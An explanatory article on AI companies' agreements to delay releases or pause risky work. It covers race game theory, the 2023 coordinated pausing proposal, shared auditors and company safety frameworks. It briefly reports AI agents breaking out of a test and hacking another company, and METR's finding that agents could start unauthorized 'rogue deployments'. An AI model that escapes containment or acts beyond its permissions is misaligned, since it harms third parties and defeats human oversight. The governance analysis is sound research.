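# Agreements Between AI Companies to Delay Releases or Pause Risky Capabilities

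## Why AI companies rush and what an agreement to wait would change

Agreements to delay or pause AI development are promises by competing companies to hold back a finished AI model, or to stop some work on new ones, until testing and safeguards are adequate. They mainly concern *frontier developers*, the companies that train AI models among the most capable available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Checking a model for dangerous abilities and building safeguards against misuse take time, and a company that takes that time may lose customers, staff or investors to one that doesn't.

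*Race pressure* is a company's incentive to cut safety work short because rivals may gain while it waits. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement, 1,171 employees of frontier developers wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) count profit motives among the obstacles to a joint slowdown and note that Anthropic and OpenAI have both been heading for very large stock-market listings.

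The promises come in several forms. A *deployment delay* keeps a finished model from customers, or from the company's own use, until the model meets a condition or a set time has passed. A *pause* stops a named activity, such as a training run or work on one capability, until some condition holds. A pause usually begins when a model reaches a *danger threshold*, a test result or capability level that the company has named in advance. *Pacing* deliberately slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, insists on that difference in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants companies to take enough time to make models safe but does not want them to halt training. A company can do any of this by itself, but a *conditional commitment* binds it only if named rivals make and keep the same promise.

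### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies each have a new model nearly ready, and each can either wait until testing is complete or rush the release. The payoffs below are illustrative and cover everything a company cares about, including profit, reputation and the chance of causing a disaster.

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 8 (rival gets 8) | 3 (rival gets 10) |
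| Company rushes | 10 (rival gets 3) | 5 (rival gets 5) |

Rushing brings a company 10 units instead of 8 if its rival waits, and 5 instead of 3 if its rival rushes. Rushing is better by 2 units either way, so both companies rush and get 5 each, although each would get 8 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the name to the AI companies in July 2026. Goodwill doesn't solve it, because even a company that is certain its rival will wait gains by rushing.

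A fine of 3 units for rushing against a rival that waited would cut the lone rusher's payoff from 10 to 7. That is less than the 8 each company gets when both wait, so neither gains by rushing alone and waiting together is stable. But rushing together is also stable, because the fine doesn't apply when both rush. A company that expects its rival to rush still gets 5 by rushing and only 3 by waiting.

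Some writers call this kind of game a trust dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. It cites earlier arguments that the race between states was always a trust dilemma, because racing raises everyone's risk of war and loss of control. If that is right, states need confidence in each other more than they need fines. Companies are probably a harder case, because a company that waits alone is certain to lose business quickly, while the shared harm from racing may never come.

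Even with the fine in place, a company should wait only if it is confident enough that its rival will wait too. Let q be the probability that the rival waits. Waiting is then worth 8q + 3(1 − q), and rushing is worth 7q + 5(1 − q). These are equal at q = 2/3, so a company that thinks the probability is lower should rush.

When there are several leading companies, each needs more confidence in each rival before agreeing to wait. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts four biggest labs, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. If there are four companies, and one rushing is enough to spoil the wait for the other three, the two-thirds threshold applies to the chance that all three rivals wait. If the rivals decide independently, a company must think each is about 87% likely to wait.

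### Why someone has to check

A fine deters only if somebody notices the breach. If checkers catch a breach with probability p, a company that cheats on a waiting rival expects a payoff of 10 − 3p. The promise holds only if this is no more than the 8 the company would get by waiting, so the checkers have to catch at least two breaches in three.

A larger fine can make up for weak checking. In theory, a fine of 20 units works even if checkers detect only one breach in ten. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and one that expects to win the whole market may not care much about a fine. Doubts about checking also compound doubts about the rival. A company should wait only if p times q is at least 2/3, so if checkers catch 80% of breaches (p), the company needs to be at least 83% sure that its rival will wait (q). The rival makes the same calculation, and poor checking gives it a reason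 to cheat, which lowers q.

A promise to delay a release is easy to check because anyone can see whether a company has released a model. Outsiders have far less evidence of a training run, or of a company privately using a model it has told the public it is holding back. An *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with access to a company's work much like an employee's, could check for both. Amodei calls such evaluators the key step in making any pacing promise verifiable.

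### When the companies meet again and again

Repeating the choice can deter a breach as a fine would. Suppose the two companies face the same choice with every new generation of models, and each waits as long as the other has always waited but rushes forever after one breach. Let d be the weight a company puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Waiting forever is worth 8/(1 − d). A breach brings 10 once and 5 in every later round, which is worth 10 + 5d/(1 − d). Waiting is therefore at least as good as a breach when d is 0.4 or more.

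Most established firms would easily meet that threshold. Slow detection raises it. If the rival takes two rounds to notice the cheating, the cheater collects 10 twice, and the patience required rises to about 0.63.

The bigger problem is that d includes the chance that there will be a next round. A company might discount the future by only a tenth per round but see just a 40% chance that the race will still be open in the next one. Its effective patience is then 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which is too low for the promise to hold. The problem is worse if a company could end the race by being the only one to rush, because it would win the final prize and its rivals would have no later round in which to retaliate.

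People who worry about one company gaining a runaway lead usually have *recursive self-improvement* in mind, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then help build the next. Amodei says that this has started to happen across the industry. It is uncertain whether it would let one company pull ahead permanently. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) calls the case for a definite finish line speculative and suggests that AI might be a perpetual race to stay ahead. But it accepts that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a game played once, which would make cooperation harder. An agreement to wait therefore looks most fragile to the companies that take the possibility of a runaway lead most seriously.

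### More rivals, and more knowledge about them

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each team choose how much safety to give up, rather than limiting it to two options, and worked out where the choices settle. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

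A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The ceiling µ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting, which gains a team little when µ is high.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also slightly raises the risk of disaster in the one race in n that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), which falls to zero when µ reaches en.

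The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everybody's. With µ set at 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Four teams, e = 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| Four teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 36% | 39% |

In this model, danger rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level to its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. Two teams with nearly equal capabilities therefore take almost no precautions, and adding more teams shrinks the typical lead.

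However, more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own strength and skill matters a lot. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to four lowers the risk from about 4.7% to 3.1%. Only weak teams take risks in that setting, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. Public information can also be safer than private information when µ and e are both low, although having no information is never more dangerous than either.

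The AI industry of 2026 is closest to the right-hand column. Companies sell their models, and outsiders test them and publish the scores, so everybody knows roughly who is ahead, apart from what the companies have not released. That is discouraging, but the model also assumes a single winner. With several leading companies, it could overstate or understate the danger. A team has less reason to gamble if second place is still profitable. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes the whole literature for concentrating on winner-takes-all races, since AI development need not be one. However, Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's safety level, and a careless company can do damage without winning. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI, one of several leading companies, broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

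The result about information complicates any agreement, because checking compliance requires information. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements depend on. Evaluators could ease the problem by reporting whether a company kept its promise without reporting how strong its models are. But a company that announces it has paused at a danger threshold still reveals to its rivals what it has built.

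### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote, start from a table like the one above and ask what would make cooperation more likely. By cooperation they mean developing AI responsibly, which includes being willing to delay a release until the developer has shown that the system is safe. They don't mean that companies should stop competing on everything else. They name five conditions:

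- *High Trust*: each company thinks it likely that the other will cooperate. This is q in the worked game.
- *Shared Upside*: both gain a lot if both cooperate (the 8s).
- *Low Exposure*: a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much (the 3).
- *Low Advantage*: a company that defects alone doesn't gain much (the 10).
- *Shared Downside*: both do badly if both defect (the 5s).

In Low Advantage, the fine of 3 units works, but a company still needs to be two-thirds confident that its rival will wait. If business customers pay extra for a well-tested model, so that a company waiting alone gets 4.5 instead of 3, it needs to be only one-third confident. If regulators and lawsuits instead cut the payoff from rushing together from 5 to 2, with the fine still in place, waiting is better whatever the rival does.

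Drug companies also profit from being first, but they don't generally compete by cutting back on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that regulators, courts and buyers penalize them for safety failures. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and the largest harms could exceed what any company or insurer can pay.

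They also compare two cases of industries policing themselves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants on behalf of the companies that run them, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, possibly because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties. Two programs are not much evidence, but they are consistent with the arithmetic on fines.

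Amodei describes a pressure that would affect Low Exposure without any regulator. New recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this account of Anthropic's success. Amodei also concedes that the effect is strongest for the leading company, and that taking the lead speeds up everyone else.

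Askell and colleagues spell out the limits of their analysis. It considers two companies that can only cooperate or defect. Real companies can fall short without meaning to, and agreements are often so vague that nobody can tell whether they were breached. Close competition also makes the problem worse, and with several leading companies, at least one rival is usually close.

Unlike the companies in the table, real companies are usually not level with each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, while a safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at its own steady rate. In the strategy it studies, the firm behind always races, which is less reckless than it sounds because a firm that is catching up does not push the frontier any higher. The firm in front races to a chosen distance above the safety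 threshold and then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. Firms that are level pause only if they are not too far above the threshold, and otherwise they race.

With several followers instead of one, the leader's pause would presumably end when the nearest caught up, which might take only weeks. The followers may also be careless while catching up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that being behind led to unsafe development in a simplified AI race.

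### Promises that bind only those who make them

A conditional commitment directly supports Low Exposure, which means limiting what a company loses if it waits and its rival doesn't. Suppose the promise in the worked game takes effect only if both companies sign. A company that signs can then no longer be left waiting alone, with a payoff of 3, because its rival openly refused. If either refuses, both rush and get 5 each, and if both sign and keep their word, they get 8 each. As long as checkers catch enough of the cheating, a company loses nothing by signing and may gain 3.

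*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies promises of this kind in a more detailed model. Pairs of developers race through about 100 rounds of work for one large prize. In each round, a developer works either safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which is free and s times faster. Unsafe work carries a risk r of a disaster that wipes out everything that developer has earned.

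Races fall into three zones, depending on r, the risk that careless developers lose everything. Two careless developers reach the prize s times sooner than two careful ones, so the pair does better by being careless as long as (1 − r) × s is more than 1. With s at 1.5, this holds for any risk below 33%, and the paper treats risk-taking in that zone as desirable innovation. Above 78%, developers choose safety unprompted. Between 33% and 78%, they face a dilemma. Both would do better by working safely, but each is drawn to unsafe work because a careless developer racing a careful one takes the whole prize.

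Before a race, the two developers may promise each other to work safely, and the promise stands only if both agree. Han and colleagues then let five strategies compete:

- promise and keep the promise, but leave punishment to others;
- work safely without promising;
- promise and cheat;
- refuse to promise, and work unsafely in the open;
- promise, keep the promise, and punish a partner who cheats.

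In a simulated population of 100 developers, each tends to copy developers that are doing better. Punishing a developer that breaks its promise slows down both that developer and the one that punishes it. An outside institution can also do the punishing. Developers that refuse to promise are not punished.

When there were no promises, anyone who worked unsafely was punished. Punishment that slowed the offender a lot and the punisher only a little suppressed risk-taking even where the risk was low. Weak punishment left a lot of unsafe work in the dilemma zone. When developers could make promises, those who openly refused took over in the low-risk zone, and those who kept their word and punished cheats took over in the lower part of the dilemma zone. Above that, most worked safely without promising anything. Results were similar when an institution did the punishing. Again, some cheats survived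 when punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat.

The 33% line is questionable because it depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If each disaster also caused outsiders losses ten times the lost prize, the same calculation would put the line at about 3%. Even without harm to outsiders, the line depends heavily on the size of the prize and the length of the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses the same payoffs per round with a smaller prize and a race of about nine rounds. There, two careful players expect 59 points each and two careless ones expect 68 × (1 − r), where r is the risk of disaster, so careful players do better once the risk exceeds about 13%. For frontier developers, whose worst accidents could harm people far beyond their own customers, the range of risks at which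 nobody should want a promise may be very small.

Other assumptions also fit a handful of leading companies poorly. Four or five companies in what may be a single race can't learn by copying the winners of many races, as a population of 100 can. It is also unclear how one company would slow down another that had cheated. Han and colleagues mention legal contracts and damage to reputation, but both take time.

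Han and colleagues expect the same broad results with more than two developers, but leave promises among many developers to later work. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the race itself to any number of companies, and in its payoff rule a careful company's market share shrinks with each rival that skips precautions. In a two-company race, a developer can work safely with a partner who promised and unsafely against one who refused. Four companies form six pairs, but each company has only one leading model, which it develops either safely or unsafely. If three of them promise each other to wait and the fourth refuses, the three can't wait for one another and race the fourth at the same time.

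## The 2023 proposal for coordinated pausing

In the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), researchers and technology executives called on all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that companies could keep selling their existing products and doing other AI research.

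More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, but the companies didn't pause. Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that they had, if anything, sped up. The institute itself wrote in *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026) that nobody had heeded the letter.

The signatories had called for a halt of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4. The halt would have started immediately, whether or not any model was dangerous, and could have ended after six months even if no one had made the next model safe. It might also have had little effect on the leading company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time.

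In September 2023, *Coordinated pausing*, a paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, proposed a different trigger. If a frontier developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to develop a biological weapon or find security holes in software, that developer and its rivals would all stop related work until safeguards were in place. Outside testers had already checked GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for such capabilities and found none at a dangerous level, but it was unclear what a company should do if a model failed. The paper contains the fullest design for such an agreement.

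### The five steps

1. Test: developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Pause alone: whenever a model fails, its developer stops work on that model and on similar ones.
3. Notify: other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. Investigate: the developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
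5. Resume: work restarts only once the model reaches a safety threshold.

The pause covers four activities:

- development, which includes training runs under way, scheduled runs and fine-tuning (further training that adjusts an existing model);
- deployment of the failed model and of similar ones;
- access to similar models that customers are already using;
- publication of related research, which could help others build the same capability.

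A large side effect of the rule on access is that companies in the scheme could not release frontier models openly, because a company can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether companies should also stop doing the related research, not just stop publishing it. They advise companies to have other projects ready for idle computers and to avoid promising release dates.

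*Coordinated Pausing* also suggests that a model should have to meet a higher safety standard to end a pause than it would have had to meet to avoid one, with harder and more varied tests. This makes sense because a developer that has spent weeks fixing a model to pass one test may have fixed little else.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey that Schuett helped run as evidence that experts favor pausing. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to take the survey for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* and received 51 responses, about half of them from people at AI companies. Of the respondents, 98% agreed that companies should test for dangerous capabilities, and 47 of the 51 (92%, though Alaga and Schuett give 93%) agreed that a company should pause development if it detects "sufficiently dangerous" ones. Company staff agreed less strongly with pausing, averaging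 1.36 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.91 for academics and for people from civil society, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

The 92% figure is weaker support than it looks. Respondents could each choose their own threshold for "sufficiently", and the survey did not ask whether a company should stop because a rival's model had failed. Nearly all respondents (96%) wanted companies to report accidents and near misses to the authorities and to each other. But only 42% wanted companies to notify one another before releasing a powerful model, the lowest support for any of the 50 practices in the survey. Just 13% were against it, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. The experts seem to have been happier for companies to share bad news than release plans, which is mildly encouraging for step 3.

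### Who runs the scheme

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has power over the companies.

| Version | Who tests | Who enforces | Who decides on resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Developers, outside testers or both | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Contract | An outside auditor | The other developers, through penalties in the contract | The developers together |
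| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal duty | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

The version that relies on public pressure would have required the least change in 2023. Companies would publish their test results before a release, giving outsiders time to object. Alaga and Schuett like this version least because money and prestige could easily outweigh bad publicity. They think the law should eventually require pauses, since elected governments ought to have a say when public safety is at stake. But laws take time to pass, companies may lobby to weaken them, and a regulator may be reluctant to enforce them.

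The remaining two options are the contract and the shared auditor. Under the contract, an outsider tests the models, but the companies have to report their own failures to one another, watch one another for breaches and agree on when to restart. Rivals can't see inside each other's data centers, and each has a financial stake in the restart. A shared auditor would take over all three jobs. It would apply the same tests and thresholds to every company, and its access to the models would let it check at least some of what the companies do. This might also carry less risk under competition law, because each company would deal with the auditor instead of its rivals.

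The auditor's authority would still rest on contracts. A company could refuse to pause and pay damages instead, so Alaga and Schuett propose large penalties tied to revenue. In the two-company game, an auditor raises the chance of catching a breach but does not by itself raise the fine. They also admit that companies may not want to give one organization so much power. Because a pause could cost billions of dollars, a company might refuse to join even if it trusted the auditor and its main competitors had signed up.

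### An invented case with three companies

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, hire the same auditor. Alder is two weeks ahead of Birch and ten weeks ahead of Cedar. Under their contracts, a model crosses the danger threshold for hacking if it breaks into a simulated company network without human help in at least three of ten attempts. The auditor tests Alder's new model partway through training, and it succeeds in five.

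Alder stops the training run that day. It also postpones the launch, suspends customers' access to an earlier model of similar design, and holds back a paper on its training methods. The auditor tells Birch and Cedar that a model has failed the hacking test, and that any model trained with at least half as much computing power counts as similar. It doesn't name Alder, but the other two can probably guess when Alder's customers lose access. Birch's new model is large enough to count, so Birch stops too, although its own model hasn't failed any test. Cedar carries on because its biggest model used only a fifth as much computing power as the one that failed.

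Alder cuts the model off from the internet. With the auditor's help, it traces the skill to one set of training exercises, trains the model to refuse hacking requests and builds a monitor to block suspicious use. Under the contracts, each company must pass a stricter test before resuming, in which its model, with the safeguards on, may succeed at most once in 30 attempts on unfamiliar networks. Birch copies the monitor, passes after four weeks and gets permission to restart. Alder passes after six weeks because it had more to repair.

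Alder has lost its lead over Birch, and Cedar is only four weeks behind. The auditor could have preserved Alder's lead by making Birch wait until Alder was ready, but that would have idled a company whose model was already safe enough. It could have stopped Cedar too, but only by treating a much smaller model as similar. Either way, Alder has a reason to hope that the next test is less thorough.

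Alaga and Schuett expect companies to invest more in safety and share what they learn with rivals, because a failed test sets back every company. This could happen, but the same setback also gives every company a reason to press the auditor for easier tests.

Birch might also have kept training in secret. An embedded evaluator would be more likely to notice a hidden training run than an auditor that sees only the models a company hands over.

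### Where the scheme could break down

Alaga and Schuett leave it to others to set the danger threshold. They want it to be very high, because pausing is so disruptive, but not so high that dangerous models pass.

The shared trigger makes that balance harder to strike. Suppose a test wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time, and each company tests four models a year. A company pausing only for its own failures would have a 19% chance of at least one needless pause. If any failure at three such companies stops all of them, the chance rises to 46%. Requiring the model to fail a second, independent test before anyone pauses would cut it to about 3%. But if a single test catches 90% of dangerous models, requiring two failures would catch only 81%.

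Companies have had difficulty agreeing on numbers. In December 2026, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on measuring but not on the limit (*Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?*).

The definition of "similar" is just as important, since it determines who has to stop. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria but don't choose among them. A narrow definition would let a rival continue with a slightly different design, while a broad one could stop most of the industry over one company's mistake. Size and computing power are also imperfect criteria, because a better training method can give a smaller model the same ability. The auditor could instead run the failed test on every rival's model and stop those that fail. That would be fairer to Birch, but it would miss a half-trained model that was about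 to acquire the ability. Alaga and Schuett don't offer a solution and call for more research.

They suggest keeping the test questions and parts of the method secret, and using long tests in which people take part at several stages, to make it harder for developers to train a model to pass without making it safe. A company could also have one version of a model tested and release another. The version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested was not the one OpenAI released. The auditor could compare the two versions' answers to secret questions, or compare a digital fingerprint of each model file. But the fingerprint changes with every update, and companies update often, so the auditor would have to keep testing.

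Keeping tests secret also makes it harder to stop a leading company from triggering a pause dishonestly to hold back competitors. To prevent this, Alaga and Schuett propose protecting whistleblowers and conducting tests transparently so that other researchers can check them. They argue that faking a failure would take several teams, any of which might reveal it. But outside researchers can't fully check a test whose contents are secret. A shared auditor eases the conflict because it can see everything and publish only part of it, but everyone would have to trust it.

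A company that is behind has a stronger motive to trigger a pause, because it has less to lose and can use the time to catch up. Alaga and Schuett raise this problem for a variant with several auditors, where companies could disagree about whose tests count. With a single auditor, a laggard can't choose a test that its model will fail. It could still train a model on hacking exercises until it failed the common test, and then report that the leaders' models were probably similar. The laggard would have to pause too, but it could use the time to buy chips, hire researchers and prepare data. Transparency and whistleblowers are the only defenses in the paper that would apply here, and they would work poorly if the laggard could pass off the training as ordinary product work. A better defense might be to let the other companies restart as soon as their own models pass the test.

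If companies keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, capabilities may jump when large training runs restart. Alaga and Schuett reply that the rules should slow capabilities research as well as releases. This is difficult because some safety techniques also make models more capable. Alaga and Schuett propose limiting the data and computing power available for safety work during a pause, and capping the capability gains it may produce. But these limits would also slow the safety fixes needed to end the pause.

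### The parts that exist in 2026

Testing has advanced more than any other part of the proposal. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett knew of no dedicated tests for whether a model could exploit software vulnerabilities. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, the computer scientist Dawn Song writes that AI agents have found and exploited real vulnerabilities in two such tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym.

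METR, a nonprofit, is the nearest thing to a shared auditor. It began as ARC Evals, which Alaga and Schuett considered the only organization capable of the job in 2023. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but it did not think the agents could have made them highly robust against security measures.

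Under the 2023 scheme, that finding would have raised the question of whether all four companies should stop work. METR describes no threshold for deciding this and no power to order a pause. Until it approved the release of its private information, each company could leave the exercise without the public knowing. Each could also remove such information from the report. METR acknowledges that it needed good relations with the companies and tried not to invite comparisons between them, whereas a shared auditor would need to be able to tell three companies that the fourth had failed.

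METR had more independence than in some earlier work because the companies had no right to approve the public report. It also accepts no payment for its assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise covering August to October 2026. The companies still have leverage because they can refuse access next time.

Part of the notification step exists too. Alaga and Schuett had urged the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four leading developers founded in 2023, to require every member to promise to pause. Instead, its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about model weaknesses, threats to models and "capabilities of concern". The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines capabilities of concern as those that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.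 The six companies taking part are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for what members learn, including better tests, stronger safeguards and plans for responding to incidents. Pausing isn't on the list. A company might be able to justify a pause under the entry on internal safety policies, but the Forum doesn't mention a duty to stop when another member reports a dangerous capability. It also doesn't describe a common definition of a similar model or say who would have the authority to decide when paused work may resume.

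## Company promises to stop, and their exceptions for competitors

Frontier developers never adopted the 2023 pausing scheme as a whole, but several have individually promised to stop under certain conditions. OpenAI made the most drastic promise in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. OpenAI worried that the final stage of work on artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most paid work), would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The Charter's text is in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies.

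A company that sincerely promises to stop competing with a careful rival has little reason to cut corners on safety to beat it, because it is prepared to lose. In the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, its enmity toward that rival would be close to zero. But OpenAI's promise doesn't cover rivals it considers careless.

OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case and gave only a typical trigger, a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). It didn't say who would estimate that chance or decide whether a rival was value-aligned. Several companies could pass 50% at once, since more than one could build AGI within two years, and the Charter doesn't say how to choose among them. The promise also wouldn't apply while OpenAI believed it was ahead. Assisting a rival could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over data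 centers.

OpenAI kept the promise, along with the rest of its Charter, after its 2025 restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original restructuring plan. But the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit it, and Euronews concluded that the company would no longer step aside for a competitor. The Charter may still have some formal force, but a competitor would be unwise to rely on the promise.

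### How a safety framework works

Most company promises since 2023 take the form of a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards the company must have in place if a model can do certain dangerous things. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company waits. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one.

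Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is fairly typical. The company names "critical capability levels" for biological and other weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research. Staff test each new model for early warning signs, with an alert meant to go off before the model reaches a critical level. An alert leads to a response plan, which usually means more security against theft and tighter controls on use. If the model reaches a critical level, staff also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

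Google DeepMind's rules could delay a release for a long time, but they would rarely stop a training run. The company requires controls on misuse only before it releases a model to outsiders, not before it uses the model itself or develops it further. For models that are very good at AI research, the controls also apply to high-risk uses inside the company, but still not to further development. Only the requirement for security against theft could hold up development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is stricter about development. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them during development as well.

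### What changes when a rival is careless

All three leading developers have written down what a competitor's carelessness would change. OpenAI's version dates from April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to do four things first:

- confirm that the risk landscape really has changed;
- acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment;
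- assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The public acknowledgment is the most useful of the four conditions, because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has met it. The last condition is weak. If a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective.

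Google DeepMind makes its exception when judging whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, by considering what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. If similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It can also judge its own protection against theft adequate if it matches that of similar models. In 2025, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the whole framework "may depend" on whether others adopted similar protocols. The 2026 overview omits this, but still says the measures would protect society only if all relevant organizations did the same.

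The reasoning about added risk is sound in some cases. If a terrorist can already get instructions from an unprotected model, blocking those instructions in a second model changes little. But two companies with weak safeguards can each use the other's to justify their own, and then neither has a reason to improve first. The argument also fails for accidents, because each company adds its own risk. If each of five companies has an independent 1% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%, and no company's own 1% shrinks because the others are careless. Google DeepMind seems to accept this, since it considers other companies' public models when judging the controls on misuse but doesn't mention them when judging the controls on models that can do AI research.

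Anthropic has explained in the most detail how its commitments depend on competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, contains promises to delay only for "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. The policy contains no general promise to pause.

| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and ... | Its promise |
|---|---|
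| it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can make such an argument | Match or beat those competitors' safeguards, and delay until it does |
| a competitor with one has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing |

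Anthropic doesn't list the third case, which covers whatever the other two don't. Race pressure makes it the most likely of the three.

The promise about having a lead resembles the strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the leading firm pauses until its rival catches up. The promise to match careful competitors is a conditional commitment that no other company has to sign, but it requires Anthropic to know a lot about its competitors, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information. If it were 90% confident that each of three competitors was being careful, and those probabilities were independent, it would be only 73% confident that all three were.

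Anthropic has also set rules for going ahead when the risk across the industry is high. If it defends that decision partly by pointing to rivals' models, its risk report must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If that defense plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve the report.

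### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's original commitment was much stronger. Its policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter ones for more capable models. Anthropic wrote in that policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their growth outpaced the company's ability to comply with the safety procedures. This requirement had no exception for what rivals were doing.

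Anthropic kept the promise through several revisions while loosening the rules around it. In October 2024 it replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. It also raised the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left too little time for better testing. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. However, that version did not require the third level of security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic brought that level into force the same month. It argued that the main danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, not from theft.

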